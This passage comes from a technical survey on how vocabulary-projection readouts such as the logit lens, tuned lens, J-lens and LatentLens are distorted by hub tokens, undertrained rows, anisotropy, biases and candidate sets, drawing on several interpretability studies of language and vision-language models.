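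Scaling all rows to length 1, which is equivalent to using cosine, removed the inflation from Pythia at every size. It failed in GLM-4.7, where 485 rows have almost no length and all point in the same direction. Scaling moves these rows to almost the same point, so they can fill all five places in the neighbour list of any token near it. Under the dot product, a near-zero row scores about zero for every query, so it ranks at the top only when nearly all the other scores are negative.

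It isn't known why some tables have so many short rows. The three models without them use one table for both input and output. Quemy suggests that training updates every row of a shared table at each step, but changes a row of a separate input table only when its token occurs. However, short rows aren't necessarily untrained. In two small Pythia models, the shortest rows had moved as far from their starting values as the others, and in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the shortest rows belong to frequent tokens.

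### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

Early in 2023, two researchers sorted GPT-2 and GPT-J tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings appeared repeatedly, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most did not belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, these strings were among the tokens closest to the mean of the whole vocabulary.

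When asked to repeat some of these strings, GPT-3 models gave evasive replies, insults or a different word. One output "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". Several of the strings were usernames of people who had posted huge numbers of comments on a Reddit forum for counting.

This happens because developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, by running a separate program, the tokenizer, on a sample of text. A string that is common in that sample but missing from the model's training data gets a row in the embedding table that the model has little or no chance to learn.

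The inequality for short rows still holds when we measure lengths from the mean of the vocabulary instead of the origin, which explains why such tokens are near so many points. In GPT-J, some rows are as little as 0.06 from the mean, while a typical token is about 1 away. Two unrelated typical tokens are about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1.00 from a row near the mean. If a query is also 1 from the mean, an ordinary token is nearer to it than such a row only if the cosine between the token and the query, measured from the mean, is above 0.5.

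Cluster centres lie closer to the mean than individual tokens do, because averaging many tokens cancels much of what distinguishes them. If a centre is less than 0.5 from the mean, a token exactly at the mean is closer to it than any token at distance 1 from the mean, however well the directions match. Averaging many vectors before looking up the nearest token by distance is likely to cause the same problem.

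Undertrained tokens do not always end up in the middle. In the largest GPT-2, the odd strings were mostly among the tokens farthest from the mean. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe how training treats the two tables differently:

- An input row changes only when its token occurs in the text, apart from weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks parameters. An unused row keeps its small initial value or shrinks towards zero.
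- Every output row changes at every step, because the softmax assigns a probability to every token. Tokens that are never the right answer all get similar updates, away from the model's average output vector. They end up sharing a direction that gives them very low logits.

Unused rows in a separate input table can therefore become hubs under Euclidean distance. In an output table, the same tokens should get low scores for ordinary final-layer vectors. But their rows share a direction, so many of them will rank highly together for a vector that points that way, under both the dot product and cosine similarity.

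Land and Bartolo used these patterns to search for undertrained tokens automatically. They ranked the vocabulary by row length or, in models with a single table, by closeness to the average of some tokens known to be unused. They prompted the model to repeat each token in the top 2%, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. For OLMo, a small open model, they tested all 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the top 2%.

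Confirmed undertrained tokens usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B had only 10, probably in part because its developers built the tokenizer from the model's training data. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 200, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". Gemma 2B had 3,161. Even ten such tokens can affect a neighbour list if each is close to everything. They are easy to spot when they look like "cloneembedreportprint", but harder to notice when they are normal words in some language.

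Frequency also affects tokens that the model has learned well. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's cosines understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements, even after controlling for words with several meanings. They suspect that frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions, but their formal argument covers only two dimensions. If the same holds in other models, a list of neighbours ranked by cosine would tend to place common words too low.

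### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

The push on unused output rows was also the leading explanation of anisotropy. The rows of rare tokens all drift in the same direction, so they might pull the other vectors with them. If this fully explained anisotropy, models without rare tokens should have little of it.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT-2. All the models they examined that read characters or bytes instead of a large vocabulary were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes for both input and output seemed even more so. In the speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image transformers were anisotropic too, though MiT was not and ViT had a low average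 cosine throughout. Image models built from convolutions, an older design without attention, mostly showed no anisotropy.

Godey and colleagues suspect that attention itself causes anisotropy. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more similar to one another. When they added a common offset to the inputs, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer positions. Attention takes dot products between two sets of vectors. In BERT checkpoints saved during training, the means of these two sets moved into the same or opposite directions, which makes the dot products larger in magnitude and allows sharp attention. Anisotropy might therefore be useful to the model, even if it distorts similarity scores. They acknowledge that they found correlations and did not prove that sharp attention needs anisotropy.

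*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024), published the same year, contradicts their title. Machina and Mercer report that the large Pythia models are isotropic, meaning that their vectors are spread evenly around the origin. They attribute this to the final normalisation, which training adjusts in a way that evens out the vectors. They also find that the anisotropic models do not develop as the earlier theory predicted.

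Machina and Mercer are right that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers if "inherent" means unavoidable, since one family of exceptions is enough to show this. Anisotropy is still very common in transformers, and both papers find the rare-token explanation inadequate, so it makes sense to measure anisotropy in the model and layer under study. Even an isotropic model can have tokens that appear in many neighbour lists. Pythia-12B has 634 input rows shorter than half the median length, and these distort Euclidean neighbour lists however evenly the final vectors are spread.

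### When cosine values are arbitrary

What a model has learned may not fix the angles between its vectors, although we have assumed so far that it does. In some of the recommender models that Steck and colleagues studied, stretching the coordinates can change these angles without changing any prediction.

If such a model has as many coordinates as there are items to recommend, one way of stretching the coordinates gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Another way gives the same items quite different cosines.

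Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Rescaling the same trained model in three different ways produced very different patterns of item similarity.

Something similar can happen at the output of a language model. The final normalisation usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, and each logit is then the dot product of the result with a row of the unembedding matrix. If we double one of these factors and halve the corresponding column of the matrix, the logits stay the same, but the cosines between the rows change, and so can the list of tokens nearest to a given token.

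Some interpretability software multiplies the learned factors into the unembedding matrix when it loads a model, while other software keeps them separate, so two researchers could look up the cosine neighbours of the same output token in the same model and get different lists.

The logit lens avoids this problem because it applies both the factors and the matrix and scores by dot product. Cosine similarity between tokens in an output table is the most exposed to it. If the table also serves as the input embedding, its columns can't be rescaled as freely, because stretching one would change what the first layer receives. Weight decay resembles the penalty that made the cosines unique in the recommender models, and it may also fix the scale of each coordinate during training. But it does this by keeping the parameters small, regardless of how that changes the angles between tokens.

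## What vocabulary projection shows at the final layer and before it

At the final layer the logit lens is exact, because the model does the same calculation to predict the next token. At earlier layers, and for weights or steering vectors, only the analyst does this calculation, so they need separate evidence that the result means anything.

### From vector to scores

GPT-2 scores its tokens in four steps. Let h be the final residual stream vector at some position, and let h̄ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its coordinates.

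1. Subtract h̄ from every coordinate and divide by σ.
2. Multiply each coordinate i by a learned gain gᵢ.
3. Add a learned bias βᵢ to each coordinate.
4. Take the dot product with each token's row uⱼ in the unembedding matrix.

Together, these steps give token j the logit

zⱼ = (1/σ) Σᵢ uⱼᵢ gᵢ (hᵢ − h̄) + uⱼ · β.

Many newer models, including Llama, leave out the bias and the mean subtraction, and divide by the root mean square of the coordinates instead of σ.

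Only the first part of the formula depends on h. The second part, uⱼ · β, is the same for every query, so it is a popularity term. Unlike m · c, the popularity term for the dot product, it comes from the model's learned weights and doesn't depend on which queries the researcher collects.

An invented two-coordinate model shows how much the gain and the bias can matter. It uses the simpler normalisation but keeps a bias. The vector (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, so normalisation scales it to (1.4, 0.2). The gain is (0.5, 3) and the bias is (−1.5, 0.5).

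| Vector used for scoring | "tower" (2, 0) | "bell" (1, 3) | "the" (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaled only: (1.4, 0.2) | **2.8** | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| with the gain: (0.7, 0.6) | 1.4 | **2.5** | 0.5 |
| with gain and bias: (−0.8, 1.1) | −1.6 | 2.5 | **3.0** |

The top token changes at each step. For every query, the bias adds −3 to "tower", 0 to "bell" and 2.5 to "the". At the final layer, the last row is the right one because it is the one the model uses.

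At an earlier layer, the same steps still give every token a score, but the logit lens leaves out what the later layers add to the vector before the model makes its prediction. It also scales the early vector to the size a final vector would have, so it treats a weak signal like a finished prediction.

With weights and steering vectors, the bias causes a further problem. Suppose we add a vector v to the final residual stream. If σ stays roughly the same, the logit of token j changes by

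(1/σ) Σᵢ uⱼᵢ gᵢ (vᵢ − v̄).

The bias cancels because it is present both with and without v. Applying the final normalisation to v itself brings the bias back and rescales v to a standard size, however short it was. In a model with a bias, the top tokens for such a vector may just be the ones whose logits the bias raises most. If v is added at an early layer, the formula leaves out everything that later layers do with it.

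### Hubs in the model's own predictions

Even at the final layer, a small group of tokens fills most of the lists of likeliest next tokens. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni tested five open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3. They took 50,000 fragments of 20 words from each of three collections (books, Wikipedia articles and a mixed set of texts called Pile10k) and listed the ten likeliest next tokens after each fragment. They counted a token as a hub if it was on at least 100 lists.

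Each model had about 500 hubs on each collection. Multiplying the number of hubs by their average k-occurrence shows that hubs filled 65% to 83% of all places, or six to eight of the ten tokens on an average list. The biggest hubs were the line break, "the", "and", the comma and the full stop. In every model and collection, at least one token was on more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists.

The skewness of the k-occurrence ranged from 40.9 to 90.5, whereas lists filled at random would give about 0.5 or less. Vocabulary size largely explains the differences between models. Skewness was 41 to 45 for Mistral, which has 32,000 tokens, 50 to 58 for the three models with about 50,000, and 87 to 90 for Llama, with 128,000. If a few hundred tokens fill the lists and the rest go unused, skewness grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, and these figures fit that pattern closely.

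Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni also prove a theorem about distance concentration. They define the probability distance between a context x and a token y as

d(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. Distances concentrate only if their variance, divided by the square of their mean, goes to zero as the vectors gain dimensions. With v tokens in the vocabulary, the probabilities for any context sum to 1, so the mean distance is always 1 − 1/v. The variance is the average over contexts of

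(1/v) Σⱼ (p(yⱼ | x) − 1/v)².

This measures how far a prediction is from giving every token the same probability. It goes to zero only if the model's predictions become uniform for every context, which doesn't happen in a working language model.

The theorem rules out only hubs due to concentration, and the paper notes that other hubs can still occur. The softmax also preserves the order of the scores, so it could remove concentration without changing any nearest-neighbour list.

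The stronger evidence that these hubs belong on the lists is that they closely follow word frequency. In every model and collection, the rank correlation between a hub's k-occurrence and its frequency in the collection was at least 0.63. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k it was 0.71, but only 0.25 when the word frequencies came from the books. The hubs reflect the kind of text the model is given, not just a fixed set of common words. The pattern also doesn't require a learned bias in the final normalisation, since Llama, Mistral and OLMo show it without one.

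Pythia's developers published copies of the model from various points in its training. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni found hubs from the earliest copy they tested onward. The hubs' correlation with token frequency was low at first but reached 0.72 on the book data by the end of training. Training seems to have changed which tokens were hubs more than how strong the hubs were.

Predictions were also more accurate when the top token was a hub. On Pile10k, Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% when it predicted another token. Accuracy was higher for hubs in all fifteen combinations of model and collection, by 5 to 11 percentage points in most. This may only mean that commas and function words are easier to predict. The comparison also covers only the top-ranked token, and most of the places that hubs hold are further down the list.

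The paper concludes that these hubs should stay, which is clearly right for predicting text. But "the" and a comma could follow almost any fragment, so a researcher learns little from them about the topic of a passage. The list accurately shows what might come next but doesn't summarise the vector's other content well.

### Junk tokens among the output rows

The hubs are quite different when the queries are rows of the unembedding matrix. A researcher might compare these rows with one another to find out which tokens a model represents similarly. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni compared them by Euclidean distance, again listing the ten nearest neighbours of each query.

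| Model | Skewness, predictions | Skewness, rows | Examples of hubs among the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 53–57 | 28 | line breaks followed by long runs of spaces |
| OLMo | 50–57 | 48 | "remn", "glimp", "supernat" |
| OPT | 52–58 | 134 | the padding marker, "madeupword0000" |
| Mistral | 41–45 | 56 | pieces of Russian month names |
| Llama | 87–90 | 120 | code punctuation, runs of block characters |

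OPT's largest hub appeared in the nearest-neighbour lists of 49,567 tokens, nearly its whole vocabulary. None of these hubs followed word frequency, and it is hard to see what most tokens could have in common with a padding marker. Someone reading such a list as a set of related meanings would be misled.

Distances between rows were concentrated in Pythia and OPT but not in OLMo, Mistral or Llama. All five models had strong hubs, so strong hubs can occur without concentration.

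Switching to cosine cut the number of hubs in OLMo from 182 to 2, which suggests that differences in row length had caused them. In OPT, however, it made hubness worse, raising the skewness from 134 to 188. Pythia's cosine hubs developed during training, from none early on to 8 by step 64,000 and 213 at the end. One possible cause of these hubs is the shared direction that Land and Bartolo found among the output rows of unused tokens.

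Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni also found hubs when they compared the final-layer vectors of the text fragments with one another by Euclidean distance. Skewness ranged from 3.2 to 43.3, and hub fragments appeared in the nearest-neighbour lists of fragments with unrelated meanings. Nielsen et al. recommend reducing hubness before using either kind of comparison.

### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

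Before the final layer, the logit lens often returns fragments that make no sense. The tuned lens, from 2023, was an early attempt to repair this. It gives each layer ℓ a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ, and scores tokens by

W_U · norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the resulting probabilities match those at the model's output as closely as possible. But probabilities that predict the output well do not necessarily describe the vector at layer ℓ well.

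*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares the logit lens and the tuned lens with Anthropic's own J-lens. One prompt leads the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the idea of a colour to the planet Mars and then to the answer, "red". On a depth scale of 0 to 100, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

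In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. When the Anthropic researchers removed the lens's offset b_ℓ, its readouts became nearly identical to those of the logit lens. Its better predictions at those layers therefore came from the offset, which is the same for every input. The offset is much like a learned popularity term, and it can improve a lens's score for predicting the output without containing any information about the vector.

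The J-lens replaces training with derivatives. Written out, the average effect that its matrix records is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

taken over prompts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards. The average is meant to separate what a vector generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one context. Because it includes later positions, a concept can score highly without being a likely next word.

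*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's request, explains why derivatives should work better than fitting. A fitted map captures what usually accompanies a concept by the end of the model, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off much new processing, so it stays closer to what is in the vector now.

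The Anthropic researchers tested this on six sets of prompts where they knew in advance which unstated concept the model should compute on the way to its answer. They counted a concept as found if it was among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on four. On questions that take several steps, removing the J-lens direction for such a concept from the residual stream also changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

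This is good evidence that the J-lens finds directions the model uses, but weaker evidence about how to read an unfamiliar list. The researchers were looking for a word they already knew, and they accepted it at any layer. They did not count how many other words on those lists were unrelated to the computation.

The paper is open about several limitations:

- The candidates are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words at best.
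- A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them to one another.
- Some lists make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, readouts are mostly noise. This may be because the model has nothing to say yet, or because the average derivative is too crude so far from the output.

A J-lens list shows only part of what a vector contains. The researchers tried to rebuild the model's vectors as positively weighted sums of at most 25 J-lens directions, and the rebuilt part accounted for less than a tenth of the variance at every layer. That small part still has large effects on what the model says.

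Rebuilding a vector in this way also changes which words appear. Similar words have overlapping directions, so ranking words by dot product tends to return several words for the same idea. Choosing directions that jointly reproduce the vector gives a less repetitive list, because once the method has included one of these words, the others add little to the reconstruction.

Nanda and two co-workers tried the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaging over only 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typos, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks these failures may be due to their own mistakes or to the weaker model. On factual questions with several steps, intervening on the final answer worked better than intervening on the intermediate concept, perhaps because their questions were too easy. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the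 J-lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

The review also suggests a possible explanation for the paper's finding that English words often appear when the model reads other languages. English tokens may have longer rows in the output table. The scores of a longer row vary more from query to query, so it reaches the top of the list more often even if its average score is no higher. It can therefore be a hub without any popularity term. For example, if two tokens have normally distributed scores with an average of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the second will score above 4 more than 13 times as often as the first. Nanda still thinks that the paper's other evidence favours a real preference for English.

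### How much of the readout is word frequency

The J-lens was much less successful in an independent test on the two smallest GPT-2 models. The test ran 60 new prompts through each model and recorded where the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter model and at 22 of the 23 tested in the 355-million-parameter model.

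In the original paper, the Anthropic researchers also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token predictions. They consider this acceptable because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the output. They report that its advantage is in finding unstated intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 test did not check for.

At layer 9 of the smallest model, the J-lens also gave lower probabilities than the logit lens to the tokens at each of the next five positions. This finding is harder to set aside, because the J-lens should be good at words that come slightly later. The gap was 8 to 9 natural-log units, so the logit lens gave those tokens thousands of times more probability. Some of this may be poor calibration, because a lens can rank relevant words well and still assign badly scaled probabilities. Many of the tokens in ordinary text are also common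 words that a bias would favour anyway.

The test first fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences, and raising this to 150 made little difference. In the original work, ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to do better than the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts, though in a far larger model. The choice of positions mattered more. Leaving the first 16 positions out of the average improved the typical rank at early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. GPT-2's vectors at the first position are extreme outliers, so they had probably distorted the average. Even with these positions left out, the J-lens did worse at every layer.

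The size of the models is probably the more serious limitation. The smallest GPT-2 may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the J-lens is supposed to reveal, and the Anthropic researchers say they don't know whether small models have the structure they describe. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The test gives good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on small models, but it doesn't refute the results on large ones.

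GPT-2's final bias adds the popularity term uⱼ · β to every token's score, and both lenses include it. Across the tokens in the paper's sample of text, this term had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency.

| Median rank of the model's prediction, layer 0 | With the shared bias | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| J-lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

The right tokens had a median rank of 43 among 50,257, even though the vector had hardly passed through the model. They ranked that high largely because of a bias term that would have been the same for any input. Without the bias, the J-lens gave them a rank of 40,992 at that layer, which is worse than the rank of about 25,000 expected from a random ordering.

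However, even a perfect lens would do worse without the bias, because the target tokens were the model's own predictions, which are computed with it. The experiment shows that a good rank can come from word frequency, but we can't tell from it exactly how much of the rank did.

In a further experiment on the same model, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix switched it from losing the comparison to winning it at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries belonged to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions. The score improved because the lens gave nearly the same output every time, which a count of k-occurrences would have revealed.

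### Text embeddings that decode to function words

Frequency can also affect the readout through the vector itself. To use a language model for search, developers sometimes condense its final-layer vectors for a text into one, called a text embedding. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to these embeddings in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They gave three models a paragraph about how the logit lens extracts information from GPT's activations. For Mistral, the top six tokens were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and".

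Wu and colleagues suspected that text embeddings share a component that stands for an average token. To find it, they estimated the frequency p̂ of each token from a large public collection of text, and solved for the vector whose logits come closest to the logarithms of those frequencies:

ĥ = log(p̂) W_U⁺.

W_U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the (transposed) output table, which runs the step from vector to logits backwards as well as possible.

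They then split the output table into separate directions by singular value decomposition,

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of the model's vectors. Each has a singular value in Σ, which measures how much the table scales a vector along that direction. Wu and colleagues removed one direction at a time from ĥ and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The logits changed most when they removed the directions with the highest and lowest singular values, which they call the edge spectrum.

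Their method, EmbedFilter, keeps only the directions in between. If V_mid holds those columns, a text embedding e becomes

ẽ = e V_mid V_midᵀ.

| Model | Top tokens before | Top tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "the", comma, "a", quotation mark, "in", "that" | "activations", "neur", "ambre", "viewpoints", "representations", "sole" |
| Mistral 7B | comma, "the", "in", "a", opening bracket, "and" | "hidden", "activation", "hidden", "Hidden", "lens", "activ" |

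The new lists are clearly related to the paragraph, though they still contain some noise, such as "ambre" and "sole". They come from a single example, so a benchmark of 49 data sets for tasks such as search and clustering provides better evidence. The main tests combined three models with two ways of producing the embeddings, and the filter raised the average score in every combination, by 2.4% to 14.1%. Some of these gains came with only an eighth of the original dimensions.

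Dropping dimensions doesn't explain the improvement. When Wu and colleagues discarded half of the coordinates at random, or cut the vector in half, the smallest model did worse than with no filter. Keeping the edge spectrum and discarding the middle gave the worst result.

The lists of function words may be less of a fault than Wu and colleagues suggest when they describe the original vectors as a representation collapse. Training shapes the final-layer vectors to predict the next token, and "the" or a comma is often a reasonable prediction. These are the same benign hubs that Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni found, and they become a nuisance only when someone uses the vector to represent a text's meaning. The filtered list is more informative about the topic, but it no longer shows the model's next-token predictions.

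### Vectors that steer but do not decode

The opposite failure is a vector that clearly does something although its list makes no sense. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when someone adds them to its residual stream. To obtain one, Nadaf subtracted the model's average vector on prompts without examples from its average on prompts with worked examples of the task:

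FV = E[h with examples] − E[h without examples].

The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Nadaf projected the function vectors through the final normalisation and output table and looked at the top 50 tokens. Even for vectors that steered the model correctly more than 90% of the time, the top 50 included strings like "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. These models have no bias term in the final normalisation, so a fixed preference for common words can't explain these results.

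The answers are unlikely to appear because a single vector has to work for all 90 verbs in the past-tense task, so it can't point to the past tense of any particular one. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode an instruction that later layers carry out. The task of giving a word's first letter partly supports this, since about 82% of the top tokens on one Llama model were single characters, though not the right letters for specific words.

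A separate test checked whether the logit lens could read the answers from the model's ordinary vectors, without steering. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens ranked the right token in its top ten less than 10% of the time at every layer. The clearest example was the capitals task on the base version of Llama 3.1, where steering reached 88% and the logit lens 5.6%.

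Hidden information does not explain all of that 82-percentage-point gap, because the comparison is between a steered model and an unsteered one. The 5.6% came from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered model therefore rarely had the answer among its ten most likely next tokens, and the lens did not fail at that layer. The two tests also use different standards. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, while the lens counted as a success only if the answer's first token was among the top ten predictions for the next token.

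Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the share of object colours that the lens could read rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. For capitals on Llama, the share never exceeded 7.8%, even though steering worked. At the last layer, this can happen only if the answer starts later in the text or with a different token from the one the test checks for. At earlier layers, the steering could also be working through directions that the output table doesn't read.

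Nadaf tested whether a better decoder would help by using a restricted tuned lens, which can only rescale each coordinate and add an offset. This check counted 14 gaps instead of 10, and the lens closed only one of them. But such a lens can't mix coordinates, so it can't correct for a layer that stores the same information in rotated directions.

A small neural network trained to recover the answers did better, closing five of the ten original gaps. One was the first-letter task on Gemma's instruction-tuned version, where the network had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, against 8% for the logit lens. As a control, Nadaf trained a second network on the same vectors with the answers shuffled, and it reached 35%. For object colours, the real network scored 82% to 88%, but the control did as well or better, because there are so few common colours that guessing the usual ones is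 enough.

The information was therefore present in at least some of the vectors that the logit lens could not decode. Nadaf's function vectors usually worked best when added in early layers, sometimes more than 20 layers before the logit lens could decode any answers. A meaningless list from such a vector is weak evidence that the vector does nothing, because later layers change it before it reaches the output table. The J-lens accounts for the average effect of those layers, but Nadaf did not include it among the decoders.

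## How the contents of the candidate set shape the answer

A nearest-neighbour readout can only return labels that are in its candidate set. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) measured the effect of this limit in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, using 2,400 prompts that each depend on an intermediate concept the prompt doesn't name. For example, one prompt is about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unnamed concept is "black hole". They read the middle layers of five open models with Template Lens, a method whose candidates were the vocabulary plus a fixed list of 38,400 concepts.

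The candidate list contained the right concept for 25.7% of the prompts. The right concept reached the top ten at some layer for 19.9% to 23.5% of the prompts, depending on the model. When Gong and her colleagues added the missing concepts to the list, without changing the vectors or the scoring rule, the top-ten rate rose to between 67.5% and 80.8%.

### LatentLens and its judge

Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens because they doubted that token tables were good candidates for image patches, and they tested it on 15 vision-language models. They built nine by joining each of three language models (OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2) to each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only the small network that connects the two. The other six were existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

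At each layer they tested, they took 100 patches from 100 images and used LatentLens, embedding lookup and the logit lens to find five nearest candidates each per patch. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words fitted, using the whole image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. Averaged over all models and layers, it accepted 68% of patches with LatentLens, 32% with embedding lookup and 24% with the logit lens.

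To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, covering all three methods. GPT-5 agreed with their majority vote in 84.4% of cases. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51% of cases.

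GPT-5 applies the criterion much as the researchers do, but the criterion is lenient. A patch counts as interpretable if just one of the five words names something in the box, has a conceptual link to it, or names something elsewhere in the picture, so generic words can do well. In one experiment, Krojer and colleagues trained the connecting network only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture. The patches' neighbours no longer overlapped with those from the captioning version, but GPT-5 still judged about 38% of patches interpretable, accepting the same few words each time, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

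That is more than embedding lookup achieved on average across the 15 models. A connecting network that had barely begun training scored about 12%. These two figures come from one pairing of models, but they suggest that 68% should be compared with a baseline well above zero.

### What the captions contribute

LatentLens differs from embedding lookup in several ways at once, and any of them could have contributed to the gain.

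| | Embedding lookup | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Available words | the whole vocabulary | words that occur in 2.99 million image captions |
| Vectors per token | one | up to 20 at each stored layer |
| Source of the vectors | the input table | eight layers inside the model |
| What the judge saw | tokens, including fragments | whole words |

The source of the candidate vectors affects the answer even when the labels are the same. Fan and colleagues checked whether the names of objects in a picture appeared among the five tokens nearest to any of its patches. Embedding lookup found more of these names than the logit lens at shallow and middle layers, although both methods choose from the same vocabulary. When a picture contained the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned continuations such as "es" and "potato".

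The layer that candidates come from probably matters for LatentLens too. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the nearest candidates for patches at the input came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and conclude that patches enter the language model in a form that resembles partly processed text.

In Qwen2 with SigLIP, however, the nearest candidates came from layer 16 regardless of which layer the patch vector came from. A popularity term could produce this pattern if the layer-16 vectors were closest in direction to the average patch vector. Krojer and colleagues suggest that patch vectors change little through the first half of the model, so their neighbours would change little too. Both explanations may be partly right.

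Drawing the candidates from captions also makes the lists look better, whatever the vectors being read contain. The captions supply vectors for 26,862 different tokens, whereas Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000, and many of the missing tokens would make a list look meaningless. For one patch at layer 24 of Llama 3 with DINOv2, embedding lookup returned "o", "k" and "Drawable", and the logit lens returned "classpath" and two unprintable strings. LatentLens returned "a woman in a tan blazer" and "man wearing grey coat".

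"Drawable" and "classpath" come from program code and would rarely occur in a caption. A pool of captions will return visual words even for a vector with no visual content. One could separate this effect from those of context and layer by restricting embedding lookup to the tokens that occur in the captions. LatentLens also uses the source sentence to join fragments, so "b", "elf" and "ry" reach the judge as "belfry".

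About 45% to 50% of the neighbours were nouns, but Krojer and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect the captions, which come from Visual Genome and describe objects more than actions. They also found that the mix of concrete and abstract words hardly changed from layer to layer, and suggest that the language model doesn't gradually move away from concrete content. The captions may also have affected this result, because a pool with few abstract words would make such a move hard to see.

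For 20 patches, GPT-4o changed the pool directly by rewriting the phrases around the best-matching words over six rounds and keeping the versions closest to the patch vector. It found a closer phrase for 17 patches, and cosine similarity rose by an average of 0.017 across all 20. For seven patches, a different word became the best match. In one case, "the sign reads dried beef king" was replaced by "the placard shows assorted meats". The particular word therefore depended on which sentences were in the pool, but in the published examples the general subject usually stayed the same.

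The acceptance rate changes less than the listed words do. Keeping a random 1% of the pool lowered the rate only from 71.6% to 67.3%, but this tests the pool's size more than its contents, because a random sample has much the same mix of words as the whole. Retraining the connecting network from another random starting point changed the rate by 0.4 percentage points, while on average only 2.5 of the five neighbouring tokens stayed the same. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak support for any particular word on a list.

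### Hub captions and blank neighbours

Among existing models, LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33% to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The low scores might seem to show that these larger models represent images in a less word-like way.

The November 2026 update attributes the low scores to the hub captions described earlier, which affected these two models and Qwen2-VL-7B. Krojer and colleagues standardised each coordinate of the patch vectors and the caption vectors, using separate means and standard deviations for the two sets. This removed the hubs. With the same images and judge, acceptance then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers.

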